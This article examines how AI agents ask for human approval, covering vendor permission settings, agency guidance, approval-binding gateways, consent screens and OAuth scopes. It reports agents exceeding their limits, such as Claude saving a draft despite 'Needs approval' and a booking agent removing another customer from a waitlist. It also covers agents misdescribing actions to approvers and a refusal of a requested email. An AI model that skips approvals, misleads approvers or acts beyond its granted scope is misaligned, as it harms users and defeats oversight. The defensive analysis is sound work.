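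- **Allow all actions:** ChatGPT takes any supported action without asking.

The standard menu for a whole account leaves out the last setting, which is available only for some individual apps and connected accounts.

According to the help page, an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending messages or invitations to other people, creating, changing or removing files or records, applying new sharing or security settings, making purchases, and disclosing sensitive personal data. The page doesn't list any low-risk actions.

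Those examples, taken literally, include almost every change an agent could make in a connected app. "Allow low-risk actions" would then hardly differ from "Allow read actions", so OpenAI presumably lets ChatGPT make some of these changes without asking. The piano teacher can't tell from the description whether moving a lesson counts as low-risk, so she would have to try it and see whether ChatGPT asks.

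When ChatGPT asks, the user can deny the action, allow it once, or allow low-risk actions from then on. Some users can also choose "Always allow", but only for a personal account they connected themselves. OpenAI doesn't offer that choice to members of employer-managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

A saved approval can't override an employer's restrictions, OpenAI's safety protections, or the limits of the access the other service has granted. If Google lets ChatGPT only read the teacher's calendar, "Always allow" won't let it move a lesson. Switching back to "Always ask" doesn't end ChatGPT's access. The user has to disconnect the account to do that.

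Each connected account can have its own setting, so the teacher could let ChatGPT edit her studio calendar freely but have it ask about her private one. Some users want finer control. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone who tracks projects in Notion complains that ChatGPT asks before every small update. The post suggests three options narrower than "Always allow": allowing one specific action, allowing updates only to selected pages, or allowing bulk updates for 30 minutes.

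### Agents that a company's staff share

OpenAI has a simpler default for workspace agents, which staff build and share within a company. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says any action that can write data needs human approval unless the person who built the agent changes the setting. This makes it easier to predict which actions need approval than a "low-risk" standard does, but it means saving a draft needs approval just like making a payment.

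Administrators and builders can also restrict the details of an action. For example, an administrator might allow an agent to email only addresses inside the company. Such a limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it remains just as effective over many emails.

Sharing an agent makes it less clear whose permission counts. When a workspace agent runs in Slack, it generally uses a shared account connection or one that its builder set up, because Slack can't pause the run for each user to log in. A colleague may therefore start an action that uses access she was never given, under approval rules the builder chose.

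### From Operator to a permission menu

OpenAI's earlier agents relied more on the model to stop at the right moment. OpenAI folded Operator, its first browser agent, into ChatGPT agent, which it has since replaced with ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists that product's safeguards, including confirmation of "high-impact actions", refusal of certain tasks and a watch mode for some sites. The agent also paused at logins so the user could take over the browser and type the password.

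The labels in OpenAI's permission menu have changed too. An older version of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security and compliance for plugins and apps* lists the choices as "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". "Important actions" meant actions that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT. Most of the new labels describe what ChatGPT may do without asking, rather than what it will ask about. This makes it a little clearer that the user is giving up some control, but "low-risk" is no easier to define than "important".

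### Settings that didn't do what they seemed to promise

In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington checked how such settings work in practice. They first reviewed 21 proposed systems, mostly from research papers, that let individual users influence what an agent may do. They classified each by how the user states a policy, how the software turns it into a rule, and how it enforces that rule.

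Suppose the piano teacher doesn't want strangers to have her address. Six of the systems let her write that in a sentence, and five have her choose from a fixed menu. Another five don't let her state a preference and have an AI model predict it instead. If she writes a sentence, an AI model may have to translate it into a precise rule, and it can make mistakes. Twelve of the systems rely at least partly on ordinary code to block any message that breaks the rule. Others have an AI model judge each action or write the checking code.

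Michael and Roesner looked for three strengths in 21 systems: little work for the user, rules based on formal security principles, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. None had all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

In late May and early June 2026, the researchers also tested five commercial agents, using new accounts and a Gmail address created for the study. They granted each agent a few permissions, if it had any to grant, and asked it to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each setting, then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent had lost access.

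**Claude's chatbot** allowed each permission to be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though drafts were set to "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded the request as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why it hadn't requested approval, it answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They conclude that an AI reviewer sometimes waives the approval request without telling the user. That's plausible, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, and a fixed exemption for drafts could leave the same entry in the log. In either case, the user couldn't make Claude ask and could only block the tool altogether.

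The draft did no harm, and the researchers had asked for it. They don't report that Claude sent an email without approval. But someone who leaves an assistant running overnight under "Needs approval" is relying on it to ask first, and an exception she isn't told about gives her reason to doubt the setting for other actions too.

**Claude Cowork**, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept access to files for longer than its warning suggested. New sessions started without the old permissions, but an old session stayed in the app's history and still had them when the user reopened it. Someone who let Cowork delete files from a folder in June could return to that conversation in September to ask a question, and Cowork could still delete files there. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to end that access permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstall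 the app.

**ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode** asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. It also refused to send an email that imitated a prompt injection, even though the user had asked it to.

**ChatGPT's agent mode** had no permission settings for its remote browser, so the user couldn't require it to ask first, and it opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI promises on its help page that the agent will confirm high-impact actions, which could be consistent with this if the model didn't classify opening a mailbox as high-impact.

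Codex was the most transparent. Its automatic reviewer had a visible switch, which was off by default. But the switch applied to every tool in the session, so users couldn't let the reviewer handle file edits while making decisions about network access themselves.

Both ChatGPT findings are now out of date. Some users can choose "Always allow" in chat, and agent mode no longer exists.

### What governments list

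Singapore has published the most specific categories. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote a framework for organizations that use agents, which the government launched at Davos in January, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records. The May version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests human approval for four kinds of action:

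- "High-stakes actions and decisions", such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may trigger liability
- "Irreversible actions", with the examples "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments"
- "Outlier or atypical behaviour", such as opening a database outside the agent's work scope
- "User-defined" actions, such as purchases above an amount that the user chooses

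IMDA classes all "sending communications" as irreversible, which is too broad for an assistant that answers mail. By the earlier figures, asking the teacher to approve twenty replies like "see you Tuesday at four" would cost her $10 and save her 80 cents. Approving them will also make her less attentive when the next message contains her address.

The framework includes a case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It reads files freely but asks before editing them, running commands or making web requests. Approval to edit files expires when the session ends, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project or for that command. This seems backward, since a command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands, and CodeBuddy can ask again even when the user has approved a similar one.

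China's policy on AI agents divides decisions into classes but doesn't assign any operations to them. Three government bodies issued it on May 8, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). It calls for clear boundaries between "decisions reserved exclusively for users, decisions requiring user authorization, and autonomous agent decisions", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Users must also keep the final say over what an agent does on its own. Geopolitechs' commentary raises the question of whether an agent may place orders, delete files or email customers, which the policy leaves open. For lower-risk uses such as office work, the policy relies largely on companies' self-assessment and industry self-regulation, so the makers of mail assistants will probably decide for themselves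 which class each of these actions belongs in.

The US standards agency NIST has concentrated on how agents identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. In February, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, together with a paper on agent identity and authorization (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), part of a NIST blog series, continues that work. NIST doesn't appear to have published a list of actions that need approval.

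Two other US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, issued guidance in May with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends approval where mistakes could do serious damage, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means data leaving the organization's network. A request to delete logs should also wait for a person, which makes sense because an agent that can erase its logs can hide its mistakes.

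### Where the lists agree

The table compares each source's examples across the eight kinds of operation listed at the start. It leaves out China and NIST because neither assigns operations to approval categories.

| Operation | OpenAI's app menu: may need more review | OpenAI's workspace agents: ask by default | IMDA: suggests approval | ASD and partners: recommend approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
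| Reading | Not named | No | Only outside the agent's work scope | Not named |
| Drafting | If a draft counts as a record | Yes, if saved in a connected app | Not named | Not named |
| Sending or posting | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it counts as network egress |
| Deleting | Yes | Yes | If permanent | Critical records and logs |
| Running commands | Not named | Not named | Not named | System resets |
| Spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
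| Disclosing personal data | If sensitive | If the action writes data | Not named | If it counts as network egress |
| Widening its own access | Yes | Not named | Only as unusual access | Agents may not change their own privileges |

Deleting is the only operation that clearly appears in all four columns. IMDA's version is the best because it covers only permanent deletion, and a trash folder often protects the user better than a request to approve deleting 400 emails. Sending and spending are the next most common, and Meta gives the same two examples for Muse.

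Some of the gaps arise because the sources are written for different readers. The cybersecurity agencies write mainly for organizations with networks to defend, so they name system resets and logs but not purchases. They also want a person to approve any "high impact" action, so leaving out purchases doesn't mean they would let an agent spend freely.

The sources differ more over who may waive a request for approval. OpenAI lets some personal users approve future actions in advance, and lets the builder of a workspace agent change its approval rules. IMDA expects the organization to set the checkpoints and suggests that users may add their own. ASD and its partners leave the decision to the system's designers or operators and say it should not be "delegated to the agentic AI system".

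The agencies' last rule, that an agent should not decide for itself whether it needs approval, is also a good one for personal assistants, since an agent that has misread its user may also misjudge whether it needs to ask. The rule still allows an automatic reviewer to apply limits set by someone else. But if Claude did infer from a prompt that "Needs approval" no longer applied, it made a decision that the agencies don't want the system to make.

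IMDA also recommends refusing an action when no human supervisor can be reached. In a company with a night shift, this might delay a payment by a few minutes. If the piano teacher also had to approve every message, no parent would get an answer before seven. Refusing by default is sensible for the $500 deposit, but for routine replies it would remove most of the reason to have an overnight assistant.

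### Four actions that are hard to place

OpenAI names calendar invitations alongside emails, and IMDA's "sending communications" would include them. But the assistant can use the same calendar tool to block out an hour for the teacher's dentist appointment, which nobody else needs to know about. If it adds Sam's mother to a lesson, she may get a message and change her plans. Checking whether an entry includes other people would separate most of these cases, including changes and cancellations.

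The default for workspace agents would require approval to create a draft, while IMDA and the cybersecurity agencies don't mention drafts. There is little reason to ask before creating an unsent draft in a private mailbox, because it is very easy to discard. So Claude's decision to create one was reasonable in itself, even though it contradicted the setting. A draft in a shared document is different, because colleagues can read it as soon as the agent writes it.

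A rule about purchases may not cover a free subscription, because nobody pays at sign-up. But the agent still hands over an email address, accepts terms, and may start a trial that later costs money. Suppose an agent signs a teacher up for a sheet-music service that is free for two weeks and then costs $12 a month, and she would notice an unwanted subscription only after five payments, or $60. If there is a 20% chance that she doesn't want it, and an 80% chance that she would then say so if asked, asking saves 0.2 × 0.8 × $60 = $9.60 on average. A rule that requires approval only for purchases above $20 would miss both the sign-up and every payment. The agent should ask before accepting any terms that can lead to a charge.

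None of the four lists names **form submission**, and the label covers very different actions. A search box is a form, and so is an exam entry that commits a pupil to a date and the teacher to a fee. Permission settings attached to individual tools don't help tell them apart, because an agent that controls a browser does nearly everything by clicking and typing. IMDA points out that such an agent can do whatever a person could do with a computer and browser, without specially defined tools.

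In Australia, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse the removal. In response, ASD (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions, particularly when third-party services or other users may be involved.

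Reviewing every action would be too much for an overnight assistant, but the emphasis on other users is useful. The user might well have allowed "Book me a class" in advance, since it sounds harmless, but could easily have refused an approval request that read "This will remove another customer from the waiting list."

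## What an approval request should show a person who has been away: two tested designs

A request such as "This will remove another customer from the waiting list" would probably be enough for someone at the computer, but the piano teacher reads hers on a phone at seven in the morning, eight hours after she gave the instructions. She has lost track of the job, some of the facts may have changed, and the request may depend on things the assistant did while she slept.

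### Why a late answer is harder

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company run several jobs at once with Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent. Most wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. But they found its record of steps and screenshots long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

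Participants also missed errors. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

Effort alone doesn't solve this. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more faults on some than on others. An approval request should therefore point to the fact that matters, since the reader may not know what to look for.

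Delay adds another problem. At seven, the teacher may approve a Thursday lesson slot that another family took at six. The assistant may also have gone ahead before she looked. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person isn't a meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or look only after the change has been made.

Finally, steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose the teacher has told her assistant never to pass on pupils' details. At one in the morning it makes a timetable that includes names and phone numbers from her pupil list. At two it asks to email "timetable.pdf" to a parent who is interested in lessons. The request looks fine unless she knows how the timetable was made.

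### Sending the question to a phone

Software can already ask someone a question when they are nowhere near the computer. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), or CIBA, is a login standard from the OpenID Foundation. It separates the device on which a person uses a service from the device on which they prove who they are and give consent, so the two can be in different places.

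Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* applies the standard to agents:

1. The agent tells an authorization server (the system that issues access tokens) which action it wants to take.
2. The server notifies the user by push notification, email or text message.
3. The user approves or refuses, usually on a phone.
4. The server passes the decision to the agent, which acts only if the user approved.

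The agent can do other work while it waits for an answer. According to Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, the server immediately returns a reference number, which the agent's software can use to check for the answer later.

The request can carry a short message to the user. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires a readable statement of purpose in its version of CIBA. However, the system making the request supplies that statement, and CIBA doesn't check that the statement matches what will happen.

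### Expiry, silence and rechecking

Every delayed request needs an expiry time. An example in Transmit Security's developer documentation sets it at 600 seconds, which is plenty for someone logging in. With that limit, a request the assistant sent the teacher at midnight would expire at 12:10, while she was asleep. A twelve-hour limit would give her time to answer, but more could change in the meantime. It is sensible to have the request expire when the action stops being useful, such as at the recital hall's deadline for the deposit.

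The designer also has to decide how the assistant should treat silence. If it treats silence as approval, asking a sleeping person is the same as acting without asking, only later. So it should treat silence as a no for any action worth a check-in. A message such as "I'll send this at eight unless you object" suits only actions the assistant could have taken without asking.

The assistant should still treat silence differently from a refusal. It should drop the booking if the teacher refuses, but can ask again at a better time if she slept through the request. The request should also tell her what she loses by not answering, such as the date, which the hall releases at noon.

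When she approves, the assistant should check the facts again before it acts. If there is a 3% chance that the hall gave the date away overnight, and she would lose her $500 by paying anyway, skipping the check would cost 0.03 × $500 = $15 on average. That is nearly four times the $4 that asking her was worth in the original example, and the check takes a few seconds. If the price, the date or anything else she relied on has changed, the approval should lapse and the assistant should send a new request showing what changed.

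### Tying the approval to one exact action

A "yes" is only useful if it applies to the action the agent then takes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) requires that the agent be unable to produce the approval itself and that the approval cover exactly what runs. Similarly, European payment rules already require the code a payer enters to be tied to the amount and the payee.

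Their design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), puts a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway runs on a separate computer that the agent can't control. For the teacher's email, it would work like this:

1. The assistant sends the gateway the action it wants to take, with every detail: the recipients, the text and the attachment. It may add an explanation.
2. The gateway rewrites the details in a standard form and leaves the explanation out.
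3. It computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of those details changes.
4. It applies its rules, which tell it to allow the action, refuse it or ask. If it has to ask, it stores the action and gives the assistant only a reference number.
5. The teacher's phone shows a card that the gateway has drawn up from the stored details.
6. If she approves, her phone signs the digest with a passkey, a digital key that stays on the phone. The signature also covers a one-time number, so nobody can reuse it for another request.
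7. The assistant comes back with the reference number, and the gateway carries out the stored action once. If the assistant sends different details, nothing runs.

The card lists every recipient in its title and flags anyone the user hasn't dealt with before. It shows invisible characters and marks text it has shortened. The assistant's explanation appears only in a closed box labeled as untrusted.

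Binding fixes what the assistant will do, but the action may no longer be a good idea by the time it happens. If the hall has given the date to someone else, ASU will still pay the $500 that the teacher approved. An overnight assistant therefore needs both binding and a check of the service's current state just before it acts. Kodathala and colleagues mention another system, AID-Guard, that includes such a check.

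### How well binding worked

In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted tests, an approval that didn't name an exact action could always end up covering a different one. This never happened with ASU. The researchers also used a program that checks security proofs to show that the binding holds in general, under stated assumptions, including that the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.

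Most existing tools are weaker. The researchers examined ten software kits for building agents and could measure, for eight approval mechanisms, whether the action that ran was the one the user had approved. Three mechanisms fully enforced this, one did so in part, and four allowed the action to change after approval.

The trusted card made the biggest difference when the agent's description was false. The researchers replayed 609 pairings of an ordinary task with a harmful extra action from AgentDojo, a set of security tests. A simulated approver compared what it was shown with the task. When the agent wrote the description, 54% of the harmful actions got through, compared with 3% when the gateway drew up the card. That 3% consisted of actions that ASU's rules allow without asking.

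That approver was never careless, so a real person would do worse. A second simulated approver accepted the agent's explanation as true whenever one was visible. The card did not help this approver, which still let through 54% of the harmful actions. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. Leaving the explanation out is probably best for a tired person using a phone.

Cutting the card down to fit a small screen is riskier. Another simulated approver approved 20% of harmful actions when it saw only the payee and the amount, and 6% when it saw the full card.

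The researchers also tried 15 language models as automatic reviewers. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's descriptions and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the card, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of a real message. Excluding those cases, they refused 2%.

A separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own computer. But none of the experiments tampered with that computer's display, and such tampering is the main thing a separate phone protects against. The teacher needs the phone anyway because she isn't at her desk.

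ASU also has an "allow similar" button, which gives a much narrower standing permission than the one Matt Robb gave Muse. The amount and short pieces of text can vary up to a limit, but the recipient can't change, so Robb would have had to approve each new buyer. The permission also expires and covers a limited number of uses. In a test in which the recipient changed, the button reduced the share of harmful actions that got through from 20% to zero for a fairly attentive simulated approver. Despite its limits, it raised that share from 30% to 70% for a careless one, whose single bad approval also covered later actions.

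The tests used simulated approvers instead of real people, and the researchers chose how often those approvers missed problems. The percentages therefore show how the designs compare under those assumptions, not how often a piano teacher would catch a mistake.

### Showing what earlier steps add up to

ASU wouldn't have protected the pupils' phone numbers. Its card would correctly show "timetable.pdf" and the new parent's address, and the teacher's phone would sign exactly those details.

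*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen designed for this problem. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the instruction.

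The screen, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows four things:

- the user's original instruction, word for word;
- the exact action, including the file and the recipient;
- a statement of what the action would do in combination with earlier steps;
- the recorded events behind that statement, which the user can open and check.

The statement for the invoices is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It doesn't include a label of "violation", because the user decides whether it is one.

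A separate recorder supplies the information by logging what the agent does, not what it reports. When the agent writes a file, the software marks the file as derived from everything used to make it, and later copies keep the mark. If the teacher's assistant used both her calendar and her pupil list to make the timetable, the timetable would count as derived from both, even if it contained no phone numbers. This will produce some false alarms, but it makes it hard to lose track of where private data has gone. If the record has gaps, the software reports that the answer is unknown.

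Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
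| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organizing those facts. That effect is uncertain. After adjusting for the kind of task and other factors, the researchers estimated that the Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Given their model and data, the true difference has a 95% chance of lying in that range. The estimated gain in comprehension was 5.1 points, and its interval also included zero. The evidence was a little firmer that people decided faster with the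 Ledger, by about five seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the first screen and the third. So a company that can't build the Ledger would still gain a lot by adding the exact details, the user's own instruction and a log.

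### What the fuller screen costs

The asking rule, p × d × L > c, leaves out the chance that the user will refuse something she wanted. With the Ledger, people caught about 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests than with the short description. For the $500 deposit, which has a 1% chance of being a mistake, that improvement is worth 0.01 × 0.31 × $500, or about $1.54. The extra 17 seconds cost 14 cents if the user's time is worth $30 an hour. But people also refused about six more of every 100 legitimate requests with the Ledger. By these numbers, the fuller screen does more harm than good if wrongly refusing the booking costs her more than about $24.

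That result is shaky, because the gap in legitimate approvals is only seven decisions out of 120, and people are probably more suspicious when half the requests are unsafe than they would be at home. Still, when nearly every request is fine, a small rise in wrong refusals can cancel a large gain in safety. It helps if the user can easily reverse a refusal.

The Ledger had no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the Ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files.

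The volunteers also saw only correct statements, whereas real software will miss some violations. In a separate test, the software recognized 107 of 120 violations. When the recorder captured only part of the agent's activity, the software recognized 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. An overnight assistant uses mail, a calendar and websites run by different companies, so a partial record is likely.

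A clear summary can also make people too sure of themselves. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. People who found an error did so faster with the list than with the ordinary record (230 seconds on average, compared with 271). But overall accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%), and people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The Ledger's users didn't show this problem. Their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than it did for people using the log. Both studies are small, and nobody has yet tested what people do when the summary itself is wrong.

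### One action, a batch or a whole plan

Both designs ask about one action at a time. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed research prototypes and 21 agent products, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent works. They found that what a single approval covers varies.

| What the user approves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
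|---|---|---|
| One action | The request can show every detail | Many interruptions, and no view of the whole job |
| A batch of actions | One interruption covers several decisions | One "yes" can cover a bad item |
| A whole plan | The user decides before the work starts | The agent doesn't yet know many of the details |

Approval requests most commonly cover a single command, and these requests often show the least information, typically the raw command on one line. More detailed displays, such as a comparison of the old and new versions of a file, appear mostly with file edits and plans.

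*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on plans, but when a problematic action did appear, participants weren't correspondingly better at stopping it. Their success also depended on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for a decision.

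This is consistent with *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one step. The teacher can approve "offer new families a trial lesson" without learning that the offer will include a timetable full of phone numbers. But the 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people do engage with plans.

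Another reason for an overnight assistant to use a plan is that the teacher is still awake when the job starts. At eleven it can tell her that it will answer parents, move no lessons and spend up to $50, and she can correct it then. This also reveals ambiguities in her instructions while she still remembers what she meant.

The remaining requests can wait for a batch at seven. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted an agent's questions gathered into one interruption. Each item in the batch needs its own answer, and after each answer the assistant has to recheck the remaining items. If two families have asked for Thursday at four, approving the first request should withdraw the second. ASU's standard settings allow only one waiting request per session and three per user. Those limits protect people from a stream of requests during the day, but an assistant with five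 questions for the morning would have to put them all on one card.

The answers a request offers matter too. Many products offer only yes and no, sometimes with "always". Wang, Li and Tian found a few that let the user edit the action or attach a comment. Four of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to propose an alternative when the agent called them back. Without that option, someone who likes the email but not the attachment has to either refuse both and explain later, or let the email go out with the attachment.

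### Two requests for the same email

Suppose the interested parent is called Dana, and the assistant wants to offer her son a trial lesson. A poor request would look like this:

> Your assistant wants to reply to a parent about lessons. Allow?
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

Everything in it is true, and the teacher will almost certainly approve it. A better request for the same email would contain the following:

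| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Send one email to Dana Ortiz, dana@example.com. You have never written to this address. |
| Text | "Hi Dana, Leo can have a trial lesson on Thursday at 4. I'm at 12 Elm Street. Our timetable is attached." |
| Attachment | timetable.pdf, made at 1:10 a.m. from your pupil list. It contains nine phone numbers. |
| Your instruction | "Never pass on pupils' details." |
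| Effect | Dana gets your home address, your pupils' phone numbers and an offer of the Thursday lesson. |
| Checked | Thursday at 4 was free at 6:58 a.m. The assistant will check again before sending. |
| If you don't answer | The email stays unsent, and this request closes at noon. |
| Answers | Send without the attachment / Edit / Send as it is / Don't send |

Most of the approval request should come from software other than the assistant. A gateway like ASU's can fill in the recipient, the text and the file name, and a recorder like the Ledger's can trace the file to the pupil list. Ordinary code can count the phone numbers and check the calendar. A language model has to describe what the email promises, so the full text should stay on the screen where she can check the description against it.

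Each answer also has to stand for one exact action. "Send without the attachment" produces a different email from the one the assistant proposed, so the gateway has to prepare that version separately and have her phone sign it. If she edits the text, the phone should sign the edited text.

The Ledger's users took about 33 seconds per decision, and this request is about as long as theirs were. Taking that long is worthwhile when a stranger is about to receive nine phone numbers, but at that rate twenty such requests would take the teacher 11 minutes.

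## Narrow access instead of full access: a calendar and email agent under OAuth

An assistant can't misuse access it doesn't have. If the piano teacher's assistant hadn't been able to open her pupil list, it couldn't have put nine phone numbers in an attachment, and she would have had one fewer request to read at seven.

Suppose she is planning a recital with three other teachers. Before going to bed, she asks the assistant to find a free hour next week and draft an invitation to them. She hasn't asked it to send anything, so ideally its access would let it only look up free times and save a draft.

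### How OAuth gives an app limited access

The common standard for limited access to an account is OAuth. It suits overnight work because its designers wanted access to continue while the user is offline, as South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, explain. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, outline how someone connects an app to a Google account. With renewal and revocation added, the process looks like this:

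1. The assistant's app sends the teacher to Google's login page and tells Google which scopes it wants.
2. She signs in there, so the app never receives her password.
3. Google's consent screen describes what the app wants to do, and she agrees or refuses.
4. If she agrees, Google gives the app an access token that works only for those scopes.
5. The app attaches the token to each request, and Google rejects any request outside the scopes.
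6. When the token expires, the app uses another credential, called a refresh token, to get a new one without involving her.
7. She can revoke the app's access in her Google account settings.

Access tokens are often short-lived. The example token in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. If the teacher connects her account at eleven at night, a token like that expires at midnight, but the assistant can use its refresh token to get new ones and keep working until morning. The short life mainly protects her if someone steals the access token. It does little to limit the assistant, which may still have access months after the recital.

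When an app renews its token, it can ask for fewer permissions than before. The assistant could give up calendar access once it has found a free hour. But the teacher's original approval doesn't change, so the assistant can ask for calendar access again at the next renewal.

### The smallest scopes for the invitation

The table shows the narrowest scopes in Google's documentation that would work for each step while the teacher is asleep.

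| Step | Smallest scope | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Find an hour when the teacher is free | calendar.freebusy | Looking up her busy times on other dates |
| Check the three colleagues | The same, if they share their availability with her | Looking up their busy times on other dates |
| Write the invitation | None | Nothing |
| Save it as a draft in Gmail | gmail.compose | Sending email to anyone |

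The calendar scope fits the task closely. A free/busy query returns only the start and end of each busy period (Sanooei, *Google Calendar API Free/Busy Query*). The assistant can learn that the teacher is busy on Tuesday at three without learning that she is seeing a doctor. By contrast, according to Google's Calendar documentation, the broadest scope lets an app see, change, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access.

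The assistant doesn't need to read any email either, as long as the teacher types in the three addresses. Without access to the inbox, an attacker can't use an email to mislead it, and it can't leak a bank statement stored there.

For jobs that do require reading and sorting mail, the choice of scope can preserve the user's ability to undo mistakes. In Google's list of Gmail scopes, gmail.modify lets an app read, write and send email, but only the full-access scope lets it permanently delete messages without going through the trash. An agent cleaning up an inbox, as Summer Yue's was, should have the narrower scope.

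### Permission to draft is also permission to send

Google lists no scope that lets an app save Gmail drafts without also letting it send email. It describes gmail.compose as permission to "Manage drafts and send emails". A separate scope, gmail.send, lets an app send email but not save drafts. A scope for Gmail add-ons also includes sending, and it works only while the user is interacting with the add-on, so an agent can't use it to work overnight.

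Google puts gmail.send in its "sensitive" class and gmail.compose in its strictest class, "restricted", where an app that stores or transmits the data on servers has to pass a security assessment. The classes seem to reflect how much of the user's data an app can reach, not how much harm it can do. This gives developers some reason to build an assistant that sends email immediately instead of one that saves drafts for review.

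The teacher has allowed the assistant to write a draft, but its credentials also let it email anyone, and she can't change that on the consent screen. She could tell it not to send anything, but Yue's agent lost an instruction of that kind.

A better solution is to put other software between the assistant and Gmail, and have that software hold the real access token. Gmail has separate commands for saving a draft and sending an email, so the software can let the assistant save drafts but hold each email until the teacher approves it. Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope, which keeps the user's credentials away from the agent in this way. It normally checks scopes, but they suggest extending it to individual commands.

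If the software blocks sending, the draft works as a check-in. The teacher finds it in Gmail in the morning, reads it, and presses "Send" or deletes it. For a single invitation, it is even simpler to give the assistant no access to Gmail. It leaves the text in its own app, and she copies it into an email, which takes perhaps half a minute.

Making the invitation a calendar event would be worse. Google's calendar.events.owned scope would let the assistant create the event and invite the three people, but also change or delete every event on the calendars she owns, including a year of lessons.

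### Naming the recipients in advance

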